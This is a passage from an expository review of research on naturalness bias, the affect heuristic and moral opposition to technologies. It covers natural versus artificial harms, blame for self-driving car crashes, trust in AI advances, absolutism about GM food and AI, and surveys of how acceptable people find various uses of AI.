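People who have just read identical safety figures for two drugs still tend to rate the natural one as safer. This may be due to the affect heuristic, a mental shortcut in which people judge a thing's risks and benefits from one overall good or bad feeling about it.

### How the affect heuristic works

Applied to a natural drug, the heuristic has three steps:

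1. The word "natural" gives a person a good feeling about the drug.
2. The person relies on this feeling, because that is easier than weighing up evidence.
3. The good feeling makes the drug's risks seem smaller and its benefits larger.

A word such as "synthetic" may do the reverse. To put this in symbols, let *R* and *B* be the risk and benefit that a person would estimate from the evidence alone, and let *f* be the person's feeling, which is positive if good and negative if bad. Then

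perceived risk = *R* − *a* × *f*

perceived benefit = *B* + *b* × *f*

where *a* and *b* are positive numbers that show how strongly the feeling affects each judgment. If *f* rises, perceived risk falls and perceived benefit rises, even though *R* and *B* stay the same.

Real risks and benefits sometimes rise together rather than moving in opposite directions, as Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022) point out in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*. A useful technology may be safe or dangerous, but a useless one is unlikely to be very dangerous, presumably because people have little reason to keep using it.

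In the sum from the first section, the affect heuristic changes *E*, the expected value of an option's outcomes, but not *w*, the weight a person gives to naturalness itself. Someone who likes the word "natural" expects a drug described that way to be safer, and will sincerely give safety as the reason for choosing it. The preference is then instrumental, even though it isn't based on evidence about safety.

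Efendic and colleagues tested the heuristic by repeating an experiment that Finucane and colleagues published in 2000. They asked 1,552 people in the United States and Britain to rate the risk and benefit of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives on ten-point scales. Participants then read about either the risks or the benefits of each technology and rated both again.

| Information given | Predicted effect on the other rating | Average change in the other rating |
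|---|---|---|
| Risk is high | Benefit falls | −1.01 |
| Risk is low | Benefit rises | +0.74 |
| Benefit is high | Risk falls | −0.62 |
| Benefit is low | Risk rises | −0.14 |

Three of the four predictions held, but people who learned that a technology had few benefits did not come to think it riskier, perhaps because such news provokes little feeling. The text about natural gas, for example, explained that gas cannot replace electricity for lighting or running motors, which is unlikely to alarm readers.

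Efendic and colleagues warn that neither experiment shows that feelings cause the effect. Participants may have reasoned, for instance, that a dangerous power source must be expensive to run safely and so brings less overall benefit. They may also have taken "risky" and "beneficial" to mean little more than "bad" and "good". The experiments do show that information about risk alters judgments of benefit, and that information about high benefits alters judgments of risk.

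### Preferring natural harms

Foods and medicines labelled "natural" have pleasant associations, but a volcano or a dog bite has few. *Would you rather be injured by lightning or a downed power line* (Rudski et al., 2011) therefore asked 185 people, mostly American undergraduates, about ten pairs of misfortunes. Each pair had one mainly natural and one mainly artificial cause, and the researchers described the two outcomes as equally severe. Participants could say they had no preference. The table gives the answers for six pairs.

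| Harm | Natural or artificial cause | Preferred natural | No preference | Preferred artificial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broken leg | Hiking or car accident | 125 | 30 | 30 |
| Severe sunburn | Beach or tanning bed | 136 | 36 | 13 |
| Puncture wound | Dog bite or stabbing | 114 | 42 | 26 |
| Electrical burns | Lightning or power line | 86 | 71 | 28 |
| Lung cancer | Genes or smoking | 81 | 60 | 44 |
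| Temporary paralysis | Dart frog or nerve gas | 71 | 87 | 21 |

In all ten pairs, significantly more people preferred the natural cause than the artificial one. Across the pairs, about 56% of answers favoured the natural cause, 31% neither and 14% the artificial one. When the researchers analysed each person's answers separately, 97 of the 185 people had a statistically significant preference for natural harms and nobody had one for artificial harms.

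Most of the ratings fit the affect heuristic. For eight of the ten harms, more people found the artificial version scarier, and the people who found artificial harms scarier and more dangerous also tended to prefer natural ones more strongly. The exceptions were lightning and inherited cancer. Many more people found lightning scarier than the power line (127 against 27) and inherited cancer scarier than cancer from smoking (122 against 17), yet people still preferred the natural harm in both cases. If fear determined the choice, they should have preferred the artificial ones.

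The researchers also estimated that someone who found both versions equally scary, dangerous and bad would still prefer the natural one. This estimate is close to a measurement of *w* because it is the preference that remains once the options seem equal. It is probably too high, however. Five-point answers measure perceived danger only roughly, so adjusting for them removes only part of its influence.

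The pairs also differ in ways that have little to do with nature. A hike or a day at the beach is enjoyable until the injury happens, and a stabbing involves an attacker who might come back. A smoker with lung cancer may feel guilty, whereas someone with a genetic risk has no reason to. The study therefore matches the harms for severity but does not isolate the effect of naturalness.

*Human and Nature‐Caused Hazards* (Siegrist and Sütterlin, 2014) reports experiments that kept the damage constant and changed only its source. In one, an oil spill killed the same number of birds whether it came from human activity or from nature. People judged the deaths more negatively when humans had caused them. *Judging Autonomous Vehicles* (Rachlinski and Wistrich, 2022) describes another of these experiments, in which sulphur dioxide from either a volcano or a factory killed 15 people. Participants considered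 the factory accident more severe and thought it had a greater impact on the population.

Siegrist and Sütterlin found that people's feelings about each event statistically accounted for the whole difference in how they evaluated the outcomes. This supports the affect heuristic more directly than Efendic's replication does, but does not prove it, because someone who judges an event to be worse for another reason may feel worse about it as a result.

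In the same set of experiments, people evaluated nuclear power more negatively than solar power after reading identical risk information about the two. Their feelings about each energy source influenced how they interpreted the new information. But solar panels are also manufactured, and nuclear power may remind people of bombs and past accidents, so this comparison is better evidence for the role of affect than for the role of naturalness.

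People's beliefs about the cause of a real disaster are also related to how bad they think it was. In *The climate change beliefs fallacy* (2020), people who attributed climate change to human activities thought the 2017 hurricanes had worse consequences and caused more suffering than people who attributed it to natural processes did. However, the two groups probably also differed in their politics and their general concern about the climate, either of which could explain the result.

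### Belief in the benevolence of nature

People may like natural products because of a broader belief that nature is kind. Rozin and colleagues measured this belief with 24 questions, each scored from −3 to +3. The questions ranged from whether "nature is wonderful", which 97% of participants agreed with, to whether a natural or an artificial version of the same harm was worse. Of 301 American adults, 85% scored above the neutral point of zero, but the average was only 0.66, so most people think well of nature but don't consider it perfect.

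Some of the beliefs behind these scores are mistaken. Participants estimated that 61% of deaths worldwide have natural causes, but the researchers put the figure at 92%, based on World Health Organization data. The scale also included the false claim that humans created most of the deadliest poisons. The most lethal known poison, botulinum toxin, comes from bacteria.

Experience of natural disasters made no significant difference. The researchers recruited people from five disaster-prone states, and 120 said that a natural disaster had affected them, a friend or a relative. This group averaged 0.69 on the scale, compared with 0.64 for everyone else. With groups of this size, the survey could have missed a drop of about 0.1 points, but probably not a much larger one. The 59 people personally affected by a disaster also scored no lower than the rest.

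This result does not show that evidence cannot change the belief. The survey compared different people at one time instead of following the same people before and after a disaster. Even people who had not been through a disaster lived in states where hurricanes and wildfires are regularly in the news. Living through a flood also provides very little evidence about whether a herbal medicine is safe, so victims could reasonably keep their opinion of natural products.

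People who scored higher on the scale also cared more about natural food, with a correlation of 0.56. The belief the scale measures may cause this preference, but part of the correlation arises because some of the scale's questions are about whether natural foods and products are better.

### Blame as a rival explanation

People may judge a factory more harshly than a volcano because the factory, like a power line, has an owner they can blame, rather than because it is unnatural.

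Blame can make a harm seem larger even when nature plays no part. In *Intentional Harms Are Worse, Even When They’re Not*, the psychologists Daniel Ames and Susan Fiske told people about a company head whose poor investment had cut employees' pay. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Intent to Harm*, some participants learned that the investment was a mistake, and others that the head had made it deliberately so that employees would work harder. The employees lost the same amount in both versions. Scientific American's *A "Blame Bias" Distorts Our Judgment* reports that the 80 participants estimated the harm as 39% larger, on average, when it was intentional.

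Ames and Fiske found the same effect when people estimated damage in money and when they could earn a reward for accuracy. Participants' desire to blame someone statistically accounted for the whole effect. Siegrist and Sütterlin's findings about the birds and the volcano could be further examples of it, and the bad feeling that people reported could have been mostly anger.

Rudski and colleagues recognized the problem and asked a second group of 91 people about responsibility and outrage. In nine of the ten pairs, more people held a perpetrator responsible for the artificial harm than for the natural one, and in seven pairs the artificial harm provoked more outrage. Perpetrator responsibility was only weakly related to preference across the pairs (a correlation of 0.17), and the natural versions were still preferred after the researchers adjusted for responsibility and outrage. But this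 analysis is too weak to rule out blame, because it had only ten data points, one for each pair, and the ratings of blame came from different people than the preferences did.

*Perceptions of ecological risk from natural hazards* suggests that avoidability may matter as well. Its 68 respondents thought natural and technological hazards posed similar, moderate risks to ecosystems, but considered the natural ones far less avoidable. People who think a disaster was avoidable have more reason to ask who failed to prevent it.

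An experimenter could separate the effects of blame and naturalness by asking people to judge a natural disaster that officials had made worse by ignoring warnings, and an industrial accident that nobody could have foreseen. People should judge the natural disaster more harshly if their judgments depend on blame, but should still judge the industrial accident more harshly if they depend on naturalness.

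### Crashes by self-driving cars

Experiments on car crashes extend the comparison to AI. Researchers describe the same accident to everyone but vary whether a person or an automated system was driving. The car is artificial in both cases, so only the driver differs. With lightning and power lines, only the artificial hazard gives people someone to blame, but in a crash the human driver is an obvious person to hold responsible. If people disliked the artificial option only because it gave them someone to blame, they should not judge the automated car more harshly than the human driver.

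Society for Risk Analysis' *People Blame a Vehicle's Automated System More Than Its Driver* (2021) describes experiments by Peng Liu's team at Tianjin University on cars that share control with a driver. When the automated system caused a crash, participants blamed the system and its manufacturer more than they blamed a human driver who caused the same crash. They also judged the crash to be more severe, whether it injured or killed someone, and thought the victim deserved more compensation. The researchers suggest that crashes caused by automation provoke worse feelings, which would fit the affect heuristic. An earlier study by Liu, Yong Du and Zhigang Xu (2019), cited by Rachlinski and Wistrich, found that people wanted self-driving cars to be four to five times as safe as human drivers.

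Professional judges respond in a similar way. Rachlinski and Wistrich asked 967 American trial judges to assess either the fault or the damages in an accident. Judges assigned more responsibility to a self-driving car than to a human driver in identical circumstances. They also awarded more compensatory damages when the self-driving car caused the injury, although the injury and the defendant were the same. Compensatory damages are meant to cover the victim's loss, which does not depend on whether a person was driving. Like the people who read about the factory, the judges seem to have treated the same harm as larger when the cause was artificial.

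Rachlinski and Wistrich list naturalness bias as one of six possible causes. They reason that a human driver is more natural than an automated one, even though no car is natural. The other five are:

- Normality bias: people react more strongly to harm from an unfamiliar source.
- Betrayal aversion: people are angrier when something meant to protect them causes harm. In one experiment, students punished the maker of a faulty fire alarm more than the maker of a faulty refrigerator for the same fire.
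- Availability: crashes by self-driving cars receive heavy news coverage, so people remember them easily and overestimate how common they are.
- Algorithm aversion: people lose faith in an algorithm after an error faster than they lose faith in a person.
- Dislike of corporations: people may be harsher when a large company is responsible. This cannot easily explain the larger damages, because the defendant was the same in both versions.

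A self-driving car is unfamiliar, newsworthy, marketed as safe and run by an algorithm. Comparing it with a human driver therefore cannot show which of these features people are reacting to, or whether they are reacting to its unnaturalness.

Other studies suggest that expectations about what machines can do matter a great deal. *The Blame Game* (2021) found double standards in blame among 206 people who read 18 descriptions of traffic incidents. In *Public perception of autonomous vehicle capability determines judgment of blame and trust*, people blamed the self-driving car more in five of six scenarios, but in the sixth they blamed the human driver much more. A follow-up experiment traced this reversal to how much better people thought a human could have foreseen the incident. A general dislike of unnatural drivers would not by itself produce this reversal, but it could still add to the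 blame placed on the car in all six scenarios.

Cars with shared control are another exception. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Semi-Autonomous Cars* describes research by Edmond Awad and colleagues, who found that people blamed the driver more than the automated system when both made mistakes. This is compatible with Liu's finding, because Liu's participants compared a crash caused by the system with one caused by a human. People seem inclined to blame the machine less when a human could have prevented the crash.

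*Humans, machines, and double standards?* reports that people judged the same actions in accident dilemmas to be more morally permissible when a human driver took them than when a self-driving car did. One possible reason is that people can easily imagine being the driver, with only a split second to decide. Another is a general aversion to letting machines make decisions about life and death. This aversion comes closer to naturalness bias, but a person might hold it because they think machines cannot understand what a death means.

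Bing Huang, Caspar Chorus and Sander van Cranenburgh found that people weigh deaths caused by self-driving cars differently from deaths caused by human drivers, partly because they start from a different number of deaths in each case. A few extra deaths may seem more significant when self-driving cars have killed almost nobody than when human drivers already kill tens of thousands of people a year. This part of the difference should shrink as self-driving cars become common, even if they never come to seem natural.

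### Trust in AI and in other scientific advances

Crashes involve harm, but people may also react differently to good news when it is about AI. Nikolova and Angrisani (2025), in *The Impact of Learning about AI Advancements on Trust*, asked 1,491 American adults to read short texts about advances in linguistics, medicine and personal relationships. About half read about AI and the rest about science that did not involve AI. Participants then rated how much they trusted each advance. The table gives the gap in trust in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers vary.

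| Field | Advance involving AI | Advance not involving AI | Gap in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistics | Abilities of the language models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | How babies learn language through rhythm | 0.75 |
| Medicine | Detecting cervical cancer in images | An mRNA treatment for ovarian cancer | 0.23 |
| Relationships | Chatbots as romantic partners | Brain chemistry of romantic love | 1.22 |

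People trusted the AI advance less in every field. Brookings' *Why people mistrust AI advancements*, a summary of the experiment, suggests that AI in dating can feel "unnatural or even unsettling". This is a guess, because the researchers asked about fear, excitement, understanding and benefit to humanity, but not unnaturalness.

The texts also describe very different things. A participant could trust a finding about the brain chemistry of love and distrust a chatbot that acts as a romantic partner without having any opinion about AI in general. According to the experiment's registration, *In AI We Trust?*, the three fields had seen similar rates of progress in AI and in other science, but this similarity between fields doesn't make the particular advances that people read about comparable.

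The sizes of the gaps are what one would expect if naturalness mattered. The gap was smallest in medicine, where the alternative to AI was an engineered drug, and much larger in the other two fields, where the alternatives were babies and brain chemistry. But those two fields also compared an AI product with a discovery about how people work, which readers only had to believe. The experiment cannot separate the effect of this difference from the effect of naturalness.

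The answers about emotions only partly support the affect heuristic. Fear, excitement, understanding and perceived benefit together accounted for about 90% of the gap in medicine, 64% in relationships and 46% in linguistics. Fear contributed most in linguistics. In medicine it contributed almost nothing, and lower excitement about AI accounted for about half of the explained gap. If one overall feeling drove these judgments, fear and excitement should have mattered together. But an mRNA treatment may also frighten some people, which would hide any extra fear of AI.

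A closer match would be a study that describes the same cancer test, with the same accuracy, to everyone and varies only whether AI or a specialist reads the images. Participants would also say how unnatural each version seems.

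## Moral opposition that claims to ignore consequences

Consequence-insensitive opposition means saying that something should be prohibited whatever its risks and benefits. People who judge a technology by its risks and benefits may change their minds when they learn that it is safer or more useful than they thought, but some opponents say that no such news would change theirs. In the sum from the first section, anyone who meant this literally would have a *w* so large that no difference in outcomes could outweigh it.

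Psychologists have studied this attitude mostly in surveys about genetically modified food, and more recently in surveys about AI.

### The survey question

Scott, Inbar and Rozin (2016), in *Evidence for Absolute Moral Opposition to Genetically Modified Food*, asked Americans about genetically engineering plants and animals. Participants agreed or disagreed with several statements, including "I do not oppose this" and a statement that the practice should be "prohibited no matter how great the benefits and minor the risks". People who rejected the first statement counted as absolutists if they accepted the second and as ordinary opponents if they rejected it.

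Of the 803 people who gave consistent answers, 515 (64%) opposed genetic engineering, and 366 of those (71%) were absolutists. Nearly half of the 803 therefore said they would ban the technology even if it did great good and little harm.

Careless answers cannot explain such a high share of absolutists. Someone who answers at random is as likely to be classed as an ordinary opponent as an absolutist, so random answers would pull the share towards 50%. A bigger problem is that participants could not say they were unsure. In a different survey, also from 2013, 54% of Americans said they knew very little or nothing about biotechnology. The question was also not limited to crops, so some participants may have been thinking of cruelty to animals.

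*Moral Opposition to Genetically Engineered Food* (Inbar, Scott and Rozin, 2025) surveyed 1,599 people in nationally representative samples from three countries. The last column of the table below gives its results. The other columns show how the whole sample in each country divided, and come from an early presentation of the research, *In Europe and the United States, Most GE Food Opposition is Moral* (2019).

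| Country | Did not oppose | Opposed, depending on consequences | Opposed whatever the consequences | Consequence-insensitive share of opponents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 35% | 12% | 53% | 81.3% |
| Germany | 17% | 10% | 73% | 87.4% |
| France | 9% | 6% | 85% | 93.1% |

In all three countries, only a small minority of opponents say that consequences matter to them. If the answers are literally true, better evidence about safety would persuade very few opponents.

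### Whether perceived harm explains the answers

Some commentators concluded from the 2016 survey that opponents of modified food are indifferent to evidence. Hicks (2016) rejected this reading in *No, psychologists haven’t shown that GMO opponents don’t care about evidence*. Scott, Inbar and Rozin had tested the effect of arguments in a pilot study of 355 people. Some participants rated ten arguments for modified food, including that it could prevent blindness and help to end hunger, before they answered the survey question. Of these, 29% were absolutists, compared with 35% of those who answered the question first. The study was too small to rule out either no effect or a reduction of as much as 15 percentage points.

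*No Absolutism Here* (Gray and Schein, 2016) argues that absolutists do care about consequences but expect them to be bad. People who said they would oppose genetically modified food however great its benefits also tended to think that it was harmful and had few benefits. The question asked them to predict how they would judge the food in a world they did not think possible, and people are poor at such predictions. Gray and Schein compare this to asking whether child prostitution should be illegal however great its benefits. Almost everyone would say yes, but because it harms children and they could not imagine any benefits.

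Gray and Schein also reanalysed the survey data. Perceived risk predicted support for restrictions on modified food more strongly among absolutists (a coefficient of 0.56) than among non-absolutists (0.41). If absolutists ignored consequences, the link should have been weaker or absent among them.

In their reply, the three survey researchers said that Gray and Schein had misunderstood the claim. They define an absolutist as someone who refuses to accept a practice whatever its benefits, as most people do with child prostitution, and such a person may well also believe that the practice is harmful. They also argued that strong convictions can shape factual beliefs, because people who already condemn modified food have a motive to emphasize its risks. This would produce the same strong link between perceived risk and support for restrictions, and a survey that measures both at once cannot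 show which came first.

The two sides also disagree about disgust. On a nine-point scale, absolutists were more disgusted by the thought of someone eating modified food (5.48) than other opponents (4.42) or supporters (2.62) were. Gray and Schein calculated that perceived risk explained over 30 times as much of absolutists' support for restrictions as disgust did. They compared squared coefficients, which can mislead when two predictors overlap because nearly all the variation they share is attributed to the stronger one. The reply used a method that divides the shared variation between the two. By that method, perceived risk explained 30% of the variation in the whole sample and disgust 8%, so perceived risk explained less than four times as much. However, disgust distinguished absolutists from other opponents better than perceived risk did.

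"Disgust" may be the wrong word for this feeling, since people often use it for anything they dislike. In *What lies beneath?*, Royzman, Cusimano and Leeman (2017) asked 130 students how seven unpleasant events, such as seeing mould on leftovers, made them feel. At least three weeks later, the students answered absolutist questions about modified food, nuclear power and stem cells. Students who were easily "creeped out", which they understood as feeling uneasy about a possible threat, were more likely to give absolutist answers. Being easily nauseated did not independently predict such answers. This result favours Gray and Schein's view, because people who sense a threat are worried about consequences, even if they cannot say what the threat is.

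### Whether people mean what they tick

Edward Royzman's team examined the survey question in *Is Opposition to Genetically Modified Food “Morally Absolutist”?* (2020). Across five studies, most of the apparent absolutists either misunderstood the question or could not validly answer it. Absolutism fell to nearly zero when the researchers clarified the question and screened out people who could not validly answer it. When the researchers helped opponents imagine a world where modified food was safe and useful, most were willing to welcome it in that world.

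The problem resembles one in the drug experiments, where many people did not believe that the natural and synthetic drugs were equally safe. Someone who rejects the premise that modified food has great benefits and minor risks is answering based on the benefits and risks they believe it has.

However, if strong moral conviction prevents people from imagining safe modified food, screening out everyone who cannot imagine it will also remove the most committed opponents. The near-zero figure may therefore be too low, although the original 71% was probably too high.

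In *Mitigating consequence insensitivity for genetically engineered crops*, Inbar and Waldhof (2022) surveyed 3,025 Germans and asked follow-up questions to probe how firm their beliefs were. A large majority of people who opposed the crops, and a substantial minority of those who supported them, at first said that risks and benefits were irrelevant to their views. But many of them then gave answers that did not fit an unconditional ban or unconditional permission. Inbar and Waldhof conclude that the absolutist answer expresses a strong moral belief, and that policymakers should not take it as a literal demand.

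This conclusion is notable coming from Inbar, who helped run the original survey. It also fits the 2025 results, in which consequence-insensitive opponents differed from other opponents in ways that misunderstanding alone would not predict. They considered the issue more personally important, were less willing to eat modified food and were more willing to campaign against it. The question therefore seems to identify people with strong convictions, but it greatly exaggerates how many would keep to them whatever the consequences.

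### Moral opposition to AI

*The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, by Oldemburgo de Mello, Inbar, Inzlicht and colleagues, applies these ideas to AI in four studies. Moralization means coming to see something as a matter of right and wrong instead of taste or usefulness.

The first study analysed 69,890 American news headlines from 2018 to 2024. The headlines used moral language about AI about as much as about genetically modified organisms and vaccines. Its use rose sharply after the launch of major AI products, with the steepest rise within weeks of ChatGPT's release in late 2022. Headlines are only indirect evidence of what the public thinks, because journalists choose the words. A new product also brings news of lawsuits and scandals, which tends to be written in moral language whatever readers feel about AI.

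The researchers then surveyed representative samples of Americans about AI-generated art, chatbots, legal AI and AI romantic companions, along with other technologies. Few people opposed AI outright, but most of those who did said their views would stay the same even if AI proved beneficial. An earlier version of the paper reports that most opponents disregarded risks and benefits for three of the four uses: art, companionship and legal AI.

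Answers about the different uses also tended to go together. The researchers found that a single latent factor explained them best. A latent factor is a quantity that nobody measures directly but that would account for the pattern of people's answers. In a simple version of such a model,

moralization of one use of AI = *L* × *M* + *e*

where *M* is the person's general tendency to moralize AI, *L* is how strongly that tendency affects views of this particular use, and *e* covers everything specific to the use. If *M* matters a great deal, someone who thinks AI art is wrong will probably object to legal AI too, although the two have very different risks and benefits. The researchers take this as a sign of a general moral sentiment about AI.

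However, the statistics cannot establish what *M* is, because several different attitudes would produce a single factor. A person who distrusts AI companies, or expects AI to cause mass unemployment, would also have a reason to object to every use. The affect heuristic predicts the same objections from a person who simply has a bad feeling about AI.

In the last study, people from the earlier surveys did a grading task in which they could use AI. Those who had moralized AI more in the surveys used it less, even though it would have benefited them. An increase of one standard deviation in moralization was associated with a 42% decrease in AI use.

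Some participants answered the survey up to 573 days before the task, so they were not just adjusting their moral views to fit what they did in it. But moralization was not randomly assigned, and people who moralize AI may also think it is less accurate or have less practice with it. Either would be a practical reason to grade without it.

### Applying the criticisms of the food surveys

Gray and Schein's objection also applies to AI. An opponent who believes that AI art destroys illustrators' livelihoods may find it hard to imagine AI art being beneficial overall. When such opponents say their view would not change, they may only mean that they don't believe AI art could turn out well. Researchers could test this by repeating Royzman's procedure with AI, explaining the hypothetical carefully and checking whether each person accepts it. Until then, the share of AI opponents who would ignore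 good consequences remains uncertain, though the food studies suggest that the surveys overstate it.

The grading task recorded behaviour, which the original food survey did not. American shops sell many packaged foods that contain modified maize or soya, so many absolutists probably eat modified food regularly, perhaps without knowing it. In the grading task, by contrast, people who moralized AI gave up a benefit, which makes it harder to dismiss their moral views as empty talk. This does not show that they would refuse AI however large the benefit, since the 42% figure describes a reduction in use, not a complete refusal.

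Absolutists' share of the public also depends on how common opposition is. They made up 46% of the sample in the 2016 food study because so many participants were opposed. If, hypothetically, 20% of people opposed some use of AI and 60% of them were insensitive to consequences, consequence-insensitive opponents would make up only 12% of the public. A headline such as "most opponents of AI would not change their minds" could therefore be accurate and still describe a small group.

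Opposing something regardless of its consequences can be reasonable. Many people would ban the sale of human organs even if a market saved lives, and they may have thought carefully about why. In an essay written after the study, Oldemburgo de Mello accepts that opposing AI on principle could be reasonable, but questions whether it is, given what is known about AI and about how people moralize.

### Moral opposition without unnaturalness

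People can have moral objections to AI that don't depend on how natural it seems. For example, they may think that companies stole artists' work to train it, or that chatbots deceive lonely people by pretending to love them.

Scott, Inbar and Rozin's survey also included the same statements about fishing that kills dolphins, and 568 of the 733 opponents (77%) were absolutists. That is slightly more than the 71% for genetic engineering, although the obvious objection to this fishing is that it kills dolphins. People evidently give absolutist answers about practices they condemn for ordinary reasons, so such an answer alone is not a sign of naturalness bias.

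People don't always oppose what they consider unnatural. Waldhof (2023), in *Text Analyses for Identifying and Mitigating Moral Polarization*, collected Germans' descriptions of genetic engineering and their reasons for supporting or opposing it. Supporters and opponents both mostly described it as not normal, and Waldhof infers that both groups probably saw it as unnatural. Opponents gave unnaturalness as a reason for their view, along with risks to health and the environment. Supporters talked about progress and benefits for society and for poorer countries.

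In Waldhof's survey, participants almost never mentioned corporate greed when they explained their views in their own words, but it was among the most popular reasons when they chose from a list. Including "AI is unnatural" in such a list could exaggerate its importance in the same way. It is safer to let people explain their views first, and to have them rate separately how unnatural each use of AI seems.

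### Aversion to playing God

Some people object to a technology because they think it takes humans beyond their proper place. *Aversion to playing God and moral condemnation of technology and science* (Waytz and Young, 2019) reports seven studies of this attitude. The studies measured it with statements such as "playing God is morally wrong" and a claim that God should decide matters of life and death. The attitude resembles the ideational kind of naturalness preference, because people who hold it object to the intervention itself.

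People distinguish between tampering with nature and playing God. In a pilot study, people thought that emitting carbon monoxide while driving tampered with nature but did not amount to playing God. They thought the reverse about airline executives who conspire to fix prices. Playing God seems to be partly about having too much power over others, which is also a common worry about AI companies.

In one study, 365 Americans rated how far four practices involved playing God and how morally acceptable each was. A negative correlation means that people who thought a practice involved more playing God tended to find it less acceptable.

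| Practice | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Producing genetically modified organisms | −0.45 |
| Vaccinating children | −0.43 |
| Using drones that fire missiles autonomously | −0.25 |
| Using technologies that contribute to climate change | −0.17 |

The drones are the closest of these to AI, and the correlation for them is modest. Perceptions of playing God account for only about 6% of the variation in how acceptable people found them (0.25 squared). Even that figure may overstate the influence of these perceptions, because participants read a definition of playing God that included interfering in matters beyond the appropriate sphere of human influence, and agreeing that a practice does this comes close to saying it is wrong. Waytz and Young accept that people may sometimes accuse others of playing God to justify a judgment they have already made.

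Real donations are a better measure of how much the attitude matters. Waytz and Young asked 306 people to divide 30 cents between two charities that fight vitamin A deficiency, one of which promotes genetically modified "golden rice". They told participants that golden rice was the better solution and that Nobel laureates endorsed it. People with a stronger aversion to playing God still gave relatively less to the golden rice charity, but the relationship was weak (a standardized coefficient of −0.13). As with the natural drugs, a few people may accept a worse outcome for the sake of a principle, but most seem to give the principle little weight.

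Novelty also affects these judgments. Waytz and Young described to participants an established scientific procedure with known risks and a new one that reduced those risks. Participants still thought the new procedure involved slightly more playing God (3.36 against 3.09 on a seven-point scale) and was slightly less acceptable (5.08 against 5.26). In a later experiment, the pattern for science was similar, but people found a new way of sentencing drug offenders more acceptable than the established one (4.96 against 4.70). Waytz and Young suggest that people think humans already have authority over law, but that a higher power or nature governs what scientists study.

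If this is right, the aversion should be strongest when developers seem to be creating a mind or altering life, and weak when a court adopts new software. It should also fade as AI becomes established. In another experiment, people who first wrote about someone playing God rated scientific practices as slightly more acceptable than people who wrote about cooking a meal (about 4.05 versus 3.82), perhaps because remembering an example made playing God seem less unusual.

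Aversion to playing God does not clearly explain why people would rather have a human than an AI system in the same role. Someone who believes that only God should decide who lives and dies has as much reason to object to a committee of doctors allocating organs for transplant as to an AI system doing so. The aversion better explains opposition to building powerful AI in the first place.

### Religion and attitudes to AI

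If people object to AI because it seems like playing God, one might expect religious people to object most. *God or the Machine?* (2026) reports some support for this from two surveys. In a nationally representative sample of 1,021 Chileans, more religious people were more anxious about AI. Among 411 religious Americans, the more religious saw AI as more of a threat.

The American survey also measured three possible explanations: moral progressivism, the belief that God created humans in his own image, and aversion to playing God. The researchers suggest that social identity and moral attitudes towards interfering with nature may help explain the link. But both surveys are correlational, and feeling anxious or threatened is not the same as moral opposition. A religious person may dislike AI because of its consequences, for example if they worry that it will take their job or weaken their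 community.

Religious people do not avoid AI in moral matters, however. Zheng, Law and colleagues (2026), in *In God We Trust, In AI We Ask*, surveyed 695 Americans in two studies and found that those who prayed and attended services more often also sought moral advice from AI chatbots more often (correlations of 0.31 and 0.33). This seems to be mainly because religious people seek more moral advice in general. Once Zheng and colleagues accounted for how often people consulted 13 other sources, how open-minded they were on moral issues and how much moral authority they thought chatbots had, the relationship almost disappeared in the first study and partly remained in the second.

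These results are compatible with those from Chile and the United States, because a person can fear what AI will do to society and still ask a chatbot for advice. Also, all 411 Americans in the earlier survey were religious, while Zheng's participants included atheists and agnostics, so that comparison was partly between believers and non-believers.

Religiosity is therefore a poor proxy for aversion to playing God. Waytz and Young reached a similar view after finding that religiosity generally did not explain why people with this aversion disapproved of science and technology. Non-religious people may express the same objection by saying that humans should not tamper with nature.

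## How much perceived unnaturalness predicts acceptance of AI uses

Unlike most of the AI studies discussed so far, *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI* (Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) measured how unnatural people thought AI was. In this survey of 589 American adults, the more often people called a use of AI unnatural, the less acceptable they tended to find it, even after the researchers controlled for its perceived risks and benefits.

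### The survey

The survey covered 100 uses of AI. Half were personal, such as relying on AI to manage one's finances, and half were organizational, such as letting AI decide criminal sentences. Each half included ten items about how people treat AI itself, such as thanking an assistant or deleting an AI companion.

Each participant saw 12 uses from one half of the list, so about 70 people judged each use. They ticked whichever of five descriptions applied: risky, beneficial to someone, dishonest, unnatural, or likely to reduce accountability. They then rated how acceptable the use was, from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable).

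People can find different uses equally unacceptable for quite different reasons, as these three show:

| Relying on AI for | Risky | Beneficial | Dishonest | Unnatural | Reduces accountability | Acceptability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice, with no professional involved | 88% | 23% | 2% | 23% | 27% | 2.98 |
| The choice of a thesis topic | 39% | 33% | 61% | 13% | 54% | 2.99 |
| Spiritual guidance | 33% | 27% | 12% | 73% | 20% | 3.03 |

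The share of people who ticked "unnatural" ranged from 6% for ordering groceries to 97% for a romantic relationship with a robot, even though AI is artificial in every use. At least three quarters ticked it for romance or sex with AI, an AI version of themselves that talks to others after they die, a pet merged with AI, and AI that chooses their friends, looks after children or delivers a baby. This fits Hingston's idea that people object to artificial things mainly where they expect something natural.

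Eriksson and colleagues started with 12 descriptions and kept the five that best predicted acceptability in a pilot survey of 120 people. About two thirds of the AI uses in the main survey also came from the pilot, so these five were likely to predict acceptability well again.

### Predicting the rating of one use

The researchers used regression, which finds the weights that make a formula's predictions as close as possible to the actual ratings. For the 40 organizational uses that were not about the treatment of AI, the formula is

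acceptability = 5.92 − 1.64 × risk + 1.05 × benefit − 2.27 × dishonesty − 2.62 × unnaturalness − 0.99 × reduced accountability.

Each quality's score is the share of people who ticked it, from 0 to 1. If ten percentage points more people call a use unnatural, and nothing else changes, the predicted rating falls by 0.26 points.

The least acceptable use in the whole survey was letting AI make decisions about launching nuclear weapons. The formula handles it as follows:

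| Quality | Share who ticked it | Weight | Effect on the rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | 0.94 | −1.64 | −1.54 |
| Benefit | 0.08 | +1.05 | +0.08 |
| Dishonesty | 0.38 | −2.27 | −0.86 |
| Unnaturalness | 0.62 | −2.62 | −1.62 |
| Reduced accountability | 0.64 | −0.99 | −0.63 |

Before rounding, the effects add up to −4.58. Subtracting 4.58 from 5.92 gives a predicted rating of 1.34, and the actual average was 1.31.

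This prediction had an unfair advantage, because nuclear weapons were among the 40 uses that set the weights. Eriksson and colleagues therefore also predicted each of the 100 uses from a formula fitted to the other 99. To score these predictions, they used

explained variation = 1 − (sum of squared prediction errors) ÷ (sum of squared differences from the overall average).

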